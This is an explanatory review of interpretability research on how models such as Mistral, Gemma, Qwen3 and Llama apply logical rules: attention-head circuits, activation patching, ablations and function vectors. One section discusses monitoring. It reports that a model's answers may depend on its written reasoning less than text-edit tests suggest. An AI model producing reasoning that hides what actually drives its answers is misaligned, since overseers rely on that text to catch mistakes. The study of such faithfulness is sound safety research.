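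Exchanging the truth values of A and B helps to separate the fact-processing heads from the decision heads. At the fact tokens, only one set of keys in layer 16, used by the fact-processing heads, had a large effect, with a score of 0.34. The decision heads' keys had little effect, so these heads don't seem to read the truth values directly. Their queries matter instead, with a score of about 0.28 for head 8 in layer 19. This is consistent with the fact-processing heads passing on which letter is true and the decision head then attending to that letter. But both scores are well below 1, so neither component accounts for the whole effect.

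Gemma-2-9B has heads with similar attention patterns, although Google trained it on different data from Mistral's.

| Group | Where the heads attend | Layers in Mistral-7B | Layers in Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | The rule that the question is about | 9, 12, 14 | 19, 21, 22, 23 |
| Rule-moving | The letter in the question | 13, 15 | 20, 23, 24 |
| Fact-processing | The facts | 14, 16 | 24, 25, 26 |
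| Decision | The letter that begins the proof | 17, 19 | 28, 30 |

Rule-locating heads don't always come before rule-moving heads. One of Gemma's rule-moving heads is in layer 20, before three of the four rule-locating heads, so it can't be carrying the results of those three. Gemma's rule-locating heads also attend to the same rule again from the full stop and the word "Answer" after the question, and its rule-moving heads collect information from all three tokens.

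The model uses some of these heads again later in the proof. After "A is true", it has to write the rule it is applying. Changing the question also changes that rule, and when the researchers patched at this point, the rule-locating and decision heads mattered again in both models.

### Does the circuit need every group?

In the circuit test described earlier, Gemma-2-9B's 13 heads nearly matched the full model. Mistral's equivalent circuit has 14 heads and reaches a ratio of 0.98. The next table shows how much of the distance between the empty and the full circuit remains when one group of heads is missing.

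| Group removed | Effect left in Gemma-2-9B | Effect left in Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | 2% | −1% |
| Rule-moving | 31% | 1% |
| Fact-processing | 60% | 38% |
| Decision | −6% | 6% |

Hong and colleagues treat all four groups of heads as critical. The figures support that for the rule-locating and decision heads, and in Mistral for the rule-moving heads, but much less for the fact-processing heads, especially in Gemma.

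The choice of prompt pair may explain part of this. The two prompts ask about different rules, so the logit difference compares A with D. A model can rank A above D just by identifying which rule the question is about. It needs the facts to rank A above B, which this test doesn't measure. A circuit without its fact-processing heads could therefore give A and B equal logits and still do well on the test. Repeating the test on pairs with swapped truth values would show more directly whether the model needs these heads.

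Hong and colleagues also let every MLP run normally in this test. They count MLPs as part of the path from one head to the next because MLPs don't move information between tokens. They therefore tested 13 or 14 heads together with all of the model's MLPs.

The truth-value edit offers some support for the idea that the models reason "lazily", meaning that they do most of their reasoning after the question arrives. The question edit alone could not show this. In Mistral, the researchers patched each head's queries at the tokens of the facts, which could have exposed heads that combine facts before the question, and found little effect. But patching heads one at a time could miss this kind of reasoning if many heads each do a small part of it.

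### The operator heads in Gemma-2-27B

In the largest model, the researchers also swapped "and" and "or". Two heads in layer 23 (heads 13 and 31) attend to the right fact and the relevant rule, especially to the word "and" or "or" when the rule contains one. Path patching showed that these heads have the strongest direct effect on the decision heads. Two heads in layers 20 and 22 feed into the layer 23 heads and also attend to the operator, but not reliably to the right fact. Hong and colleagues suspect that these earlier heads mainly pass on which operator the puzzle contains.

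Smaller models may have operator heads too, but the researchers could not have found them with puzzles that always used "or". Some of the fact-processing heads in Gemma-2-27B also affect the output logits directly, whereas Gemma-2-9B relies more on the decision heads for this. This second difference is easier to attribute to the model itself. The researchers ran fewer experiments on Gemma-2-27B because of the compute required.

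### A three-layer model solves the task differently

Hong and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on 2 million longer puzzles. Each puzzle has five rules that form two chains, one of which contains an operator. The smallest model that reliably solved all of its test puzzles had three layers, three heads per layer and no MLPs.

This model first distinguishes the two kinds of question. For a question about the chain without an operator, a classifier can already recover the answer from the second layer at the position of the question's letter, with more than 97% accuracy. The third layer then gives that position over 90% of its attention. For a question about the chain with "and" or "or", the third layer gives that position less than 5% of its attention and attends to the rules and facts.

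One direction in the second layer's output seems to control the switch. When the researchers subtracted it on 500 puzzles about the simple chain, the model consistently gave the first letter of the proof for the operator chain. Adding it on puzzles about the operator chain shifted attention to the question's letter, as expected, but on more than 90% of these puzzles the model did not give the right letter for the simple chain. The direction appears to determine the route through the third layer without supplying the answer.

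For a question about the operator chain, the first two layers produce a shortlist of facts. A classifier trained on the residual stream after the second layer always picks a true fact if the operator is "or" and a false fact if it is "and", but it often picks the wrong fact of that type. The third layer finds the two letters that start the chain and narrows the list. To check that the model uses the shortlist, the researchers copied the residual stream at the last token from a puzzle with the other operator, which lowered accuracy from 100% to about 71%.

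The small model starts with the facts and the operator and then matches them to the rule, while the evidence from Mistral and Gemma suggests that those models use the rule first and then the facts. Both orders are logically sound. This difference is a reason to doubt that small models trained on a single task show how a pretrained model solves the same task. However, the small model's puzzles were also longer, which might partly explain why the orders differ.

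### Facts early, the expression in the middle, the question late

Chen and colleagues ask the model for a truth value instead of a proof and give it no solved examples. Just over half of their 20,000 pairs need two steps. For example, given that A is true, B is false, C stands for "A and B", and D is true, the model must determine whether "C or D" is true.

The model is supposed to work out C first, but in this example it doesn't have to, because D alone makes "C or D" true. In the other two-step examples printed in the paper, one stated fact also settles the answer. This may be why Qwen3-8B did no worse on two-step puzzles (87.6%) than on one-step puzzles (86.4%) when the facts came first. Qwen3-14B did do worse on two-step puzzles, scoring 82.7% compared with 92.6% on one-step puzzles.

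In one experiment, the researchers ablated the facts, the expression or the question, one layer at a time. Ablating the facts did the most damage in the early layers. The expression mattered most in the middle layers, and the question in the middle and late layers. This order was clearest in the Qwen3 models. Llama and Mistral showed the same order, but depended more on the question's tokens throughout.

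Patching single tokens gave similar results when the facts came first. The words "True" and "False" in the facts had the largest effect in early layers, the last token of the expression in middle layers, and the last token of the question in late layers.

Part of this order is inevitable, because any model that uses the facts has to move their information to the final token. The main finding is that the information first gathers at the end of the expression. The models also agree a little less closely than they appear to, because the researchers end the "early" stage at layer 8 for Llama and layer 13 for the other models, to fit where Llama's stages appear.

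When the expression comes first, the effect in the middle layers shifts from the truth values to tokens that refer to the facts' letters. Patching these tokens in two-step puzzles moved Qwen3-14B's probability difference by up to about 0.41, and Qwen3-8B's by about 0.15. The shift was weaker in Llama and negligible in Mistral.

### Do models return to the facts on harder puzzles?

Patching the truth values still had some effect in the late layers, especially in two-step puzzles. Chen and colleagues call this "fact retrospection" and tested whether it increases with difficulty. They grouped the puzzles by law and number of steps, and scored each group's difficulty by the model's error rate relative to other groups with the same number of steps. They then patched the clean truth values into the late layers of corrupted runs and averaged the effect for each group.

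The correlation between difficulty and late effect averaged 0.449 across the four models and two prompt orders. Randomly reshuffling the data would rarely produce a correlation this high (p = 0.0004). The relationship is moderate, corresponding to about a fifth of the variation between groups.

The researchers suggest that a model keeps using the facts when it cannot condense them into a single pass towards the answer. The result could also be an artefact of the measure. Models are likely to be less certain on harder puzzles, where the probability difference is less compressed, so the same late contribution would look larger than on an easy puzzle. Repeating the analysis with logit differences would help rule this out. Filtering the pairs is another complication, because the puzzles that remain for a difficult law may be an unusual minority.

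### Removing heads by type

Chen and colleagues also sort heads into three types:

- splitting heads, mostly in early layers, attend to the commas between statements;
- transmission heads, mostly in middle layers, gather information within a statement and carry it to its last token;
- fact-retrieval heads, in middle and late layers, attend from the expression or question back to "True" and "False".

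The researchers first selected attention heads whose removal lowered the model's support for the right answer, then assigned each one the type that best fitted its attention pattern. In Qwen3-8B with the facts first, they selected 370 heads, about a third of the model's 1,152.

To test each type of head, they replaced the outputs of its top heads with their averages over many prompts, at every token. The figures below show how much this changed the probability difference for Qwen3-14B with the facts first. More negative numbers mean more damage.

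| Heads removed per type | Fact-retrieval | Transmission | Splitting | All three types | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.09 | −0.39 | +0.02 |
| 16 | −0.37 | −0.43 | −0.14 | −0.53 | +0.03 |
| 32 | −0.58 | −0.51 | −0.21 | −0.62 | +0.05 |
| 64 | −0.74 | −0.72 | −0.39 | −0.81 | +0.04 |

The contrast with random heads is large, but the researchers drew those heads from outside the group they had already selected for its importance. A gap is therefore expected, and it is weak evidence that the three types are real. Comparing the types with one another is more useful. Splitting heads matter least at every size. The paper reports that fact-retrieval heads matter at least as much as transmission heads, but in this comparison, removing only 8 or 16 transmission heads does more damage than removing the same number of fact-retrieval heads.

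The two types of head are harder to tell apart in the other two model families. With the facts first, removing either eight transmission heads or eight splitting heads lowered Llama's accuracy from 60.2% to 55.2%, and removing 64 of either type also left it at 55.2%. These identical scores may mean that the model had begun to give the same answer to every puzzle. Llama's starting accuracy is also hard to explain, because the analysis is supposed to use only puzzles that the model had answered correctly.

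Removing eight transmission heads cut Mistral's score from 99.4% to 45.2%, and removing eight splitting heads cut it to 47.0%. Removing random heads also lowered the score sharply, so the damage in Mistral cannot be attributed to a particular type of head. The evidence for three distinct types comes mainly from the Qwen3 models.

### Why the two accounts differ

Both studies find that attention heads in middle or later layers attend back to the facts, and that information tends to collect at the end of a statement before it reaches the final token. They otherwise seem to disagree, most visibly about Mistral. Hong and colleagues explain its choice with 14 heads, whereas Chen and colleagues find that removing almost any set of heads damages the model.

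These results are compatible because the interventions remove different things. Hong and colleagues set a head's output to its value on a prompt that differs by one letter, so the head keeps everything it does on both prompts, such as tracking the format, and loses only what depends on the question. Chen and colleagues replace the output with an average over many puzzles, which removes all of the head's specific information at every token. A model can have few heads that depend on the question and still need hundreds of others to work normally. Hong and colleagues also used the base version of Mistral-7B with six solved examples, while Chen and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version with none.

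The tasks also affect when a model can start evaluating a rule. With two rules, the question determines which one matters, so evaluating either before the question is known may not be needed. Chen and colleagues' one-step puzzles contain a single expression, and the question is always about it, so the model can start evaluating it as soon as it has read the facts. Their finding that information gathers at the end of the expression therefore doesn't contradict the "lazy" reasoning in the other study.

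The results for MLPs also appear to conflict. MLPs contributed little in Hong and colleagues' patching experiments, but in Chen and colleagues' models, replacing their output with an average at the facts, the expression or the question clearly weakened the right answer. Again, patching after a change of question detects only MLPs whose output depends on the question, while replacing the output with an average detects any MLP the model needs.

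The type of answer may also matter. The first letter of a proof is already in the prompt, so attention heads can find and copy it, and the three-layer model shows that a transformer can do this without MLPs. Evaluating "not A or not B" requires computing a new truth value from those of A and B, which MLPs may do. Chen and colleagues' experiments show at which layers the MLPs matter, but not whether the MLPs store the truth values, apply the operator or combine the results.

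## Where are facts and rules applied when the model writes out its steps?

A model that answers immediately has to find the rule, check the facts and choose its answer within a few tokens of the question. Writing out the steps spreads this work over many tokens. *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026), another version of their paper on letter puzzles, traces three choices the model makes in each step: which premise to use, whether to add another, and which rule to apply.

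Every new token passes through all the layers. When the model answers without writing out steps, only the few layers above layer 30 can use a result that layer 30 produces. If the model writes the result down, the result becomes an input token, and every layer can use it from then on.

The format also makes the model choose the premise before the rule number. The model still has to consider the rules when it picks a premise, because a premise that satisfies no rule is useless. By contrast, in the puzzles that Hong and colleagues studied, Mistral and Gemma seemed to find the rule first and then the relevant fact.

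### How later steps use earlier ones

Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) examined this question in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, using small arithmetic problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". The models copy out each equation and solve it, writing "B = 2 + 3", "B = 5", "A = 1 + B", "A = 1 + 5" and "A = 6".

The researchers first trained classifiers to recover the values of A and B from the model's internal states. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best classifier for A was right 17.9% of the time while the model was reading the problem, and 100% of the time once it was writing the steps. For B, which takes only one calculation, the figures were 50.5% and 100%. Eight other models showed a similar pattern. The models therefore don't seem to work out the answer in advance and then write steps to match it.

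They then patched Qwen2.5-7B with activations from a problem with different numbers, one equation and four layers at a time. A patch counted as a success if the model wrote the other problem's value. Patching "B = 2 + 3" in the model's written steps changed the 5 in "B = 5", but patching the same equation in the original problem had almost no effect. The 5 in "A = 1 + 5" likewise depended on the written "B = 5". Each step relied on the most recent place where the model had written the information it needed. Models outside the Qwen family depended slightly more on the original problem.

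The model still uses the original problem after it starts writing, since it copies equations from there. The researchers fixed all the text before the token under study, so patching the problem could not change an equation the model had already copied. The experiment shows that little information from the problem reaches that token except through the written text. The format contributes to this result by repeating each equation just before the model needs it. The letter puzzles never repeat a rule, so the model has to return to the list of rules at every step.

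Unlike rules, facts are repeated in the letter puzzles, because the model writes an updated list of everything known so far after each step. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (2026), by the same three researchers as the letter-puzzle study, describes attention patterns in Qwen3-8B that fit this format. Some heads link a newly derived premise to its copy in the list, and others link it to later steps. The paper reports where the heads attend, but does not use patches to test whether the model needs them.

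### Which layers read and which decide

Nguyen and colleagues patched attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, phi-4, and three Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 30 billion parameters. In each model, the heads that matter at the changed text (reading heads) tend to lie in earlier layers than the heads that matter just before the choice (decision heads). Part of this order is unavoidable, as in Chen and colleagues' results.

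The decision heads also differ in depth. Nguyen and colleagues averaged the scores of the top heads in each layer and found roughly the same order across models:

1. matching the conditions of rules with known premises, mostly in the middle layers;
2. following the search order shown in the solved examples;
3. selecting premises and rules;
4. deciding whether to stop adding premises.

The researchers compare this with human reasoning, in which a person checks a rule's condition before applying the rule. But the order of the list shows how deep in the network each choice forms. It isn't a sequence of operations within a single pass through the model, because the model makes the choices at different tokens. By the time it chooses a rule number, it has already chosen the premise and closed the brackets, and each of those choices involved every layer.

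It is also only an average, which individual heads don't always follow. In Llama, information about rule conditions comes together in a head in layer 19, while information for rule selection comes together in layers 17 and 28.

Rule selection depends on the fewest heads. In Llama, a single head scores above 0.3, and the highest scores in the Qwen models are above 0.12. The researchers suggest that a few heads are enough because the premise is already written out, so little remains to be determined. Copying the changed letters can't explain these scores, but the heads may only be passing on a rule number computed by other heads.

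Some heads serve several purposes. In Llama, heads 1 and 2 in layer 10 and head 12 in layer 11 are among the top reading heads for facts, for rules and for rule conditions. All three kinds of edit change capital letters in the prompt, so these heads may process letters in general, without distinguishing facts from rules. Head 24 in layer 17 contributes to several of the decisions. In the Qwen models, decision heads are shared more often than reading heads.

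### How much of the effect a few heads restore

Nguyen and colleagues patched the top-ranked heads, about 3% of the total, as a group. This restored nearly all of the logit difference for the choices of premise and rule, and 60% to 85% of it for the choice to stop or add another premise.

The rest of the stopping decision may depend on lower-ranked heads or on the unpatched MLPs. The decision could also be harder to attribute to a few heads because it depends on both whether a rule needs a second premise and whether the facts include one.

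Reading heads restored less than decision heads. One reason may be that patching a head's output at the changed letter doesn't change the letter itself. If the corrupted prompt contains K instead of O, the residual stream at that token still starts with the vector for K, and later heads can copy K from there regardless of what the patched heads add. A low score for the reading heads is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't need to read the fact. Reading may also involve many heads that can replace one another, as the researchers suggest.

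To test whether the heads depend on the unusual notation, the researchers ranked them again with two more natural formats. In one, the model names the premise and then writes "apply Rule2, we get 'U'". The study has ten roles, one for reading and one for deciding under each of the five edits. At least three of the top five heads stayed the same for all ten roles in Llama and for seven in Qwen3-8B.

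The overlap for longer lists depended on the role. For heads that select premises and rules, it was mostly 80% to 100%, even in lists of 27. Two random lists of 27 heads in Llama would share less than one head on average. For most of the reading roles in Qwen3-8B, the overlap fell to 40% to 70%.

The heads linked to search order were the least stable. With longer lists, fewer than half of the heads that read the order of the examples were the same across formats. Among the heads that apply this order, only one or two of the top three matched. The scores are low and spread over many heads, so small differences can change the ranking. The letter-puzzle study therefore gives much better evidence for heads that select premises and rules than for heads that carry out a search strategy.

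All three formats divide the reasoning into the same steps, with the premise before the rule, so the overlap doesn't show that a model would use the same heads if it could write out its reasoning in any format.

### Disabling the heads

The patching experiments test one choice at a time, after text that is already correct. In a separate test, Nguyen and colleagues set the outputs of selected heads to zero at every token and let the models write their own solutions. For each of the three choices, they disabled the top five reading heads and the top five decision heads together (the top eight of each in phi-4). These are about 1% of a model's heads for each choice, or about 3% for all three.

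The table shows the percentage of correct steps on letter puzzles with seven solved examples. The "condition matching" heads were found by changing what a rule requires, which affects whether the model adds another premise.

| Model | Rule selection disabled | Premise selection disabled | Condition matching disabled | All three disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.1% | 25.4% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
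| Qwen3-4B | 0.6% | 42.3% | 32.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.6% | 15.5% | 6.2% | 0.3% |
| phi-4 | 8.4% | 36.3% | 60.5% | 0.0% |

With no heads disabled, Llama got about 50% of the steps right and Qwen3-8B about 65%. Disabling a random 3% of heads did less damage than disabling the 1% selected for a single choice.

Disabling the rule-selection heads does the most harm in every model. This may be partly due to how the researchers score steps. Once the model has written the premise, usually only one rule number is correct, but several premises may be equally valid, so a model that can no longer identify which premise to choose can still pick an acceptable one by luck.

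The effect of disabling the condition-matching heads varies much more, from almost total failure in Llama to 60.5% of steps correct in phi-4. Phi-4 may spread this work over more heads than the researchers disabled, or rely more on other components. Many steps also need only one premise, so a model that always closes the brackets after the first letter could get those steps right.

In Llama, the three ablations overlap because the same three reading heads in layers 10 and 11 are in the top five each time, so some of the damage in each column probably comes from the same heads. Losing them can't fully explain the near-total failure in rule selection, since the model still gets 25.4% of steps right when the researchers disable them along with the premise-selection heads. Each ablation also removes reading and decision heads together, so the table can't show which group matters more.

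A model could fail this test only because it no longer writes in the required format. The researchers checked whether every line matched the template, regardless of which letters and numbers it contained. Llama kept the format in all of its outputs with its rule-selection heads disabled, even though almost none of its steps were correct. In all four models, at least 97% of outputs kept the format when the researchers disabled the heads for only one choice.

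With all three groups disabled, Qwen3-8B and phi-4 kept the format every time, and Llama kept it in 89.6% of cases. Qwen3-4B kept it in only 8.8%, so its score of zero in the last column is weak evidence about reasoning. The researchers suggest that some of its heads also help produce the structure of the text. The first column is better evidence for this model, because its format stayed intact there while its accuracy fell to 0.6%.

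The heads are thus important for applying rules in these puzzles, but setting them to zero also removes anything else they do. Nguyen and colleagues also ran ablations on established benchmarks, including one of general knowledge, where disabling all three groups hurt performance more than disabling random heads.

### Does the answer follow from the written step?

A model could write plausible steps and reach its answer by another route, so finding the heads that write a step doesn't show that the model later uses it. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane tested whether two Qwen3 models use their written steps. Their flip-to-target measure counts a changed answer only if the new answer was predicted in advance.

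Their puzzles require two to six lookups, with 50 puzzles of each length. For each model, the researchers kept only the puzzles it solved in the exact format requested, which left 224 of the 250 for Qwen3-4B and 120 for Qwen3-1.7B. They then replaced the activations at the name in one written step and one layer at a time, and let the model continue writing.

These are the results for Qwen3-4B. The first two rows are for layer 8, which the researchers chose as their main layer.

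| Intervention | Answers that changed to the predicted one |
|---|---|
| Patch the written step | 76.9% |
| Patch a random position instead | 11.3% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt and let the model write every step again | 83% |
| Edit the name in the written text | 88.2% |

In most cases, the model's answer depended on the particular name it had written. Patching after the answer never changed the answer, as expected. Patching in a name from an unrelated puzzle made the model answer with that name in only 1% to 15% of cases.

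The researchers treat the 83% from patching the prompt fact as a ceiling for the method. Patching a written step gives 76.9%, which they report as about 96% of this ceiling, but it is closer to 93%. The ceiling also isn't strict, because the model has to write the whole solution again after a patch to the prompt, which gives it more chances to make a mistake than a patch to a single step does.

Layer 4 gave a similar result to layer 8, at 78.3%, but the effect disappeared by layer 20 of 36. The later tokens seem to read the name from the lower and middle layers, so changing it in higher layers makes no difference.

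Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its written steps than Qwen3-4B. When a step was patched at the best middle layer, the smaller model's answer followed the patch 54.8% of the time overall, falling from 68.4% on puzzles with two lookups to 29.7% on those with six. In Qwen3-4B, the rate stayed between 75% and 79% at every length. The smaller model's rates cover only the puzzles it solved in the required format, which were fewer than half of the total, so its long puzzles are a selected group.

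### What the swaps imply for monitoring

Some developers hope to monitor models by checking the reasoning that models write out for signs of mistakes or harmful intentions. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what determines the model's behaviour. A common test of this is to edit the text of a step and see whether the answer changes, as in the last row of the table.

On the same steps in Qwen3-4B, text editing produced the predicted answer 11.4 percentage points more often than patching did. Only the text edit produced it in 111 cases, and only the patch did in 14. The gap was largest on the easiest puzzles, at 20.2 points for two lookups, and fell to 6.6 points for six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that anyone using text-editing scores for monitoring should treat them as upper bounds on how much the answer depends on the written steps. They add that the scores overstate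 this dependence most on easy problems, where people are also most likely to trust fluent reasoning.

The gap may also arise because editing the text changes the name in every layer, while a patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below. The model can still use the original name from those layers when it processes later tokens, so the patch may fail even when the answer depends entirely on the written step. In that case, patching underestimates that dependence. The researchers acknowledge that text edits are visible to the model in a way that patches aren't, and that patches in the earliest layers come close to replacing the word itself. Patching several layers together would help show how much of the gap comes from patching only one layer.

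The larger model relied more on its written steps, which is more encouraging for monitoring. But the researchers note that two small models from one family can't establish a general trend. Their puzzles also contain only facts to look up, with no conditional rules. Even a high score wouldn't show that the written reasoning is complete, because an answer can depend on every written step and also on something the model never writes down.

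### Comparing runs with and without written steps

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) uses a much coarser pair, in which the model writes out its reasoning in one run and answers directly in the other. The experiment runs Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 short arithmetic word problems. The clean prompt contains a solved example with reasoning, and the corrupted prompt contains one with only the answer.

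The two runs have different lengths, so their tokens don't line up. The researchers therefore copied one head's output at one written token in the clean run to a single place in the other run, just after the words "The answer is". They repeated this for every head and every written token.

Patching one head at a time produced no meaningful shift towards the clean run. The researchers then grouped the written tokens by part of speech, chose the three best heads for each group, and patched all of these heads together. This reduced the average distance between the two runs' predictions from 0.39 to 0.24, on a scale from 0 for identical predictions to about 0.69. Patching in activations from a different problem had a weaker effect, and random activations did not reproduce the reduction.

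In Llama, by contrast, one head had a score above 0.3 for choosing a rule. The models and tasks differ, and so do the prompt pairs. When a rule moves up one line, the two runs differ mainly in which number should come next, and one head can account for much of that difference. Runs with and without written reasoning differ in the solved example, the text before the answer, and often the answer itself, so no single head is likely to account for much of the difference between them.

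The coarse pair also makes the result harder to interpret. The model got 11 of the 32 problems wrong even when it wrote out its reasoning, so moving closer to the clean run doesn't always mean moving closer to the right answer.

Dura and colleagues also set the selected heads to zero while the model wrote its reasoning. Accuracy fell from 65.6% to 0%, but only to 37.5% when they zeroed the same number of random heads. On bare equations such as "14 + 312 =", zeroing the selected heads lowered accuracy from 34.4% to 9.4%, while zeroing random heads made no difference. At least some of the selected heads therefore help with arithmetic whether or not the model writes out its reasoning, and the researchers don't regard them as a circuit for reasoning alone. They chose the heads for each problem separately and tested them on that same problem, so the results don't show whether one fixed set would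 work on new problems.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, patch in the opposite direction. They copy activations from the run without reasoning into the written steps of the other run, and measure how far the log probability of the right answer falls. As a control, they do the same at an equal number of random tokens outside the steps. Their index compares the two drops:

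`index = (drop from steps − drop from control) / (drop from steps + drop from control)`

If patching the steps lowers the log probability by 3 and the control lowers it by 1, the index is 2 / 4 = 0.5. The researchers set the index to 0 when it is negative or when both drops are tiny.

On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several pieces of general knowledge, Qwen3-4B had an average index of 0.0000, which looks very different from the 76.9% that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found for the same model. The task may be one reason, because a model can answer many general-knowledge questions from its weights, but its weights don't contain the connections between made-up names in a lookup puzzle.

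The index can also be zero when the model does use its steps. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out that attention may already have moved the information from the steps to other tokens by the layer they patch. In the swapping experiment, patches to written steps likewise stopped working in the upper half of Qwen3-4B. But this can't fully explain the result, because the index was zero in the lowest layers too. The control may also have done as much damage as the main patch. If both lower the log probability by 3, the index is 0, even though the model clearly needed the steps. Reporting the two drops separately would show whether this happened.

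## How is a rule traced when the prompt does not state it?

In the letter puzzles, a researcher can edit the rule because the prompt states it. Models also follow rules that the prompt does not state. If the prompt shows a rule only through examples, the researcher can change the rule by changing the examples. If the model learned the rule in training, the rule is in the weights, which are the same in both runs, so the researcher can change only whether the prompt satisfies the rule's condition.

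### Separating a rule from the tokens that illustrate it

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied two patterns in Llama3-70B. In the ABA pattern, the third item repeats the first, and in the ABB pattern, it repeats the second. The prompt gives two complete examples and the start of a third, such as "K M K, R T R, P Q", and the model has to add the last item, here P. The real prompts use random English tokens, so the model can't rely on associations between words. The model got 95% of these prompts right.

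Rewriting the examples as "K M M, R T T" would change both the rule and the answer (from P to Q), so a head that only copied a letter could score well. The researchers therefore use two kinds of pair, and in both they copy activations from the second prompt into the first.

| Pair | First prompt | Second prompt | Answer if the patch carries the rule | Answer if the patch carries the letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
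| Rule changes, answer stays | K M K, R T R, P Q (answer P) | M K K, T R R, Q P (answer P) | Q | P |
| Rule stays, answer changes | K M K, R T R, P Q (answer P) | K M K, R T R, Q P (answer Q) | P | Q |

When the two prompts follow different rules, both have the answer P, and corresponding examples end in the same letter. A patch that carries only a letter therefore doesn't change the answer. A patch that carries the rule "repeat the second item" changes the answer to the first prompt to Q, which isn't correct for either prompt. When the two prompts follow the same rule, only a patch that carries the letter can change the answer.

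The score is the rise in Q's logit relative to P's. The researchers didn't divide it by the gap between the unpatched runs, which could be close to zero when both prompts have the answer P. They averaged the scores over only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly.

### Abstraction, induction and retrieval

The two kinds of pair pointed to three groups of attention heads, which the researchers interpret as three stages:

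1. Symbol abstraction heads act in early layers, at the last item of each example. In "K M K", such a head attends from the second K to the first and seems to copy its place in the example rather than the letter itself.
2. Symbolic induction heads act in middle layers, at the last token of the prompt. They attend to the last item of each example and predict which place the next item should repeat.
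3. Retrieval heads act in later layers, also at the last token. They attend to that place in the unfinished example and copy the letter there.

Patching abstraction and induction heads had an effect when the rule changed, and patching retrieval heads had an effect when the letter changed. The more detailed descriptions of these heads come from their attention patterns and from comparing their outputs across prompts. The outputs of the abstraction and induction heads mostly depended on the item's role in the pattern but also kept some information about the particular token, so Yang and colleagues call the mechanism only approximately symbolic.

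They also removed heads in order of score, starting with the highest. The probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero for each of the three groups. When they started with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers instead, they had to remove almost all of the heads to get the same result.

### Copying from ten examples to one or none

Smaller models need more examples to follow these patterns. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, reports that Gemma 2-2B completes 17% of ABA prompts correctly after one example and 99% after ten. Mostly the same heads mattered however many examples the prompt contained, but some of their scores grew up to eightfold.

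Wessel then copied activations from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one or none. These prompts have different lengths, so Wessel matched positions by their role, such as "last item of an example". The two prompts in a pair end with the same two tokens, and if the shorter prompt has an example, it is also the last example in the longer one. The table shows Gemma 2-2B's accuracy on 200 ABA prompts.

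| Heads patched | One example | No examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 1.0% |
| Abstraction only | 19.5% | Not possible |
| Induction only | 70.5% | 31.0% |
| Induction only, from a prompt with different tokens | 54.0% | 23.0% |
| Retrieval only | 67.0% | 17.5% |
| All three groups | 87.5% | 56.0% |
| Random heads outside the three groups | 9.0% | 0.5% |

Without examples, the prompt "P Q" doesn't establish a rule, so accuracy here is just how often the model writes P. When Wessel patched activations from a run with ABB examples into the same kind of prompt, the model wrote Q 73% of the time.

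These results could partly reflect copied answers. The longer and shorter prompts have the same answer, so patching a retrieval head can copy in the answer itself. Wessel argues that copying the answer would raise accuracy to 99%, the model's normal score with ten examples, whereas patching only the retrieval heads gives 67% and 18%. But copying could also produce these lower scores if the unpatched parts of the model counteracted it. In Llama 3.1-8B with no examples, patching only the retrieval heads even gave higher accuracy (48%) than patching only the induction heads (36%).

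The prompts with different tokens give better evidence because they follow the same rule but share no tokens with the shorter prompt, so they can't supply its answer. Patching induction heads from these prompts still raised Gemma's accuracy from 17% to 54% with one example. Llama's accuracy reached 83% whether or not the tokens matched. Patching with different tokens produced about two-thirds of the gain from matching tokens in Gemma and half in Qwen3-4B, so the induction heads in these two models also seem to carry some token-specific information.

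Wessel concludes that examples strengthen a circuit that is already in the weights. The weights don't change between prompts, so the heads are present however many examples the prompt contains. The more informative finding is that mostly the same heads apply the rule each time, and that their outputs from a prompt with many examples also work in a prompt with few.

The circuit may be partly specific to the task. Wessel also tested Gemma on letter sequences, where the rule might turn "a b c" into "a b d". The top induction and retrieval heads were the same as before, but the model used different abstraction heads. Wessel did not repeat the copying experiment on these sequences.

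### Function vectors

A function vector is a single vector that makes a model perform a task without examples. To make one, researchers average the outputs of selected heads over many prompts that demonstrate the task, then add the averages. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) lists the heads that produce function vectors separately from symbolic induction heads, but Yang and colleagues found that the two groups are largely the same heads. The scores for the two roles correlated at 0.82.

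Wessel made one function vector for each rule from 29 heads in Gemma 2-2B and added it to the residual stream at the last token of prompts without examples. The vector is unlikely to work by supplying the answer, because averaging over prompts with different tokens removes most information about any particular answer.

| Intervention | ABA | ABB |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 11% |
| Add the function vector | 86% | 88.5% |
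| Add it and remove the retrieval heads | 13% | 28.5% |
| Add it and remove the induction heads | 65% | 89% |
| Add a random vector of the same length | 0% | 0.5% |

The vector seems to specify the rule, while the model still needs the retrieval heads to find the right token. The vector fully replaces the induction heads for ABB but only partly replaces them for ABA.

However, Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get these results. At its original strength, it raised ABA accuracy to only 2%. The experiment therefore shows that later heads can use a very strong version of this signal, but they may use the much weaker signal in an ordinary run differently.

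### Do all models need the same three stages?

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small transformers only on the ABA and ABB patterns. The models developed abstraction heads in the first layer, but no induction or retrieval heads. The models kept the two candidate tokens in separate parts of the residual stream at the last position. Later layers then moved the token selected by the rule into the part of the stream that produces the output.

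The researchers also tested whether they could swap one rule for the other. They calculated the average difference between ABA and ABB activations at the third item of the example, then added or subtracted it at every layer. They counted a swap as successful only when the model gave the answer required by the other rule, much like in the flip-to-target test.

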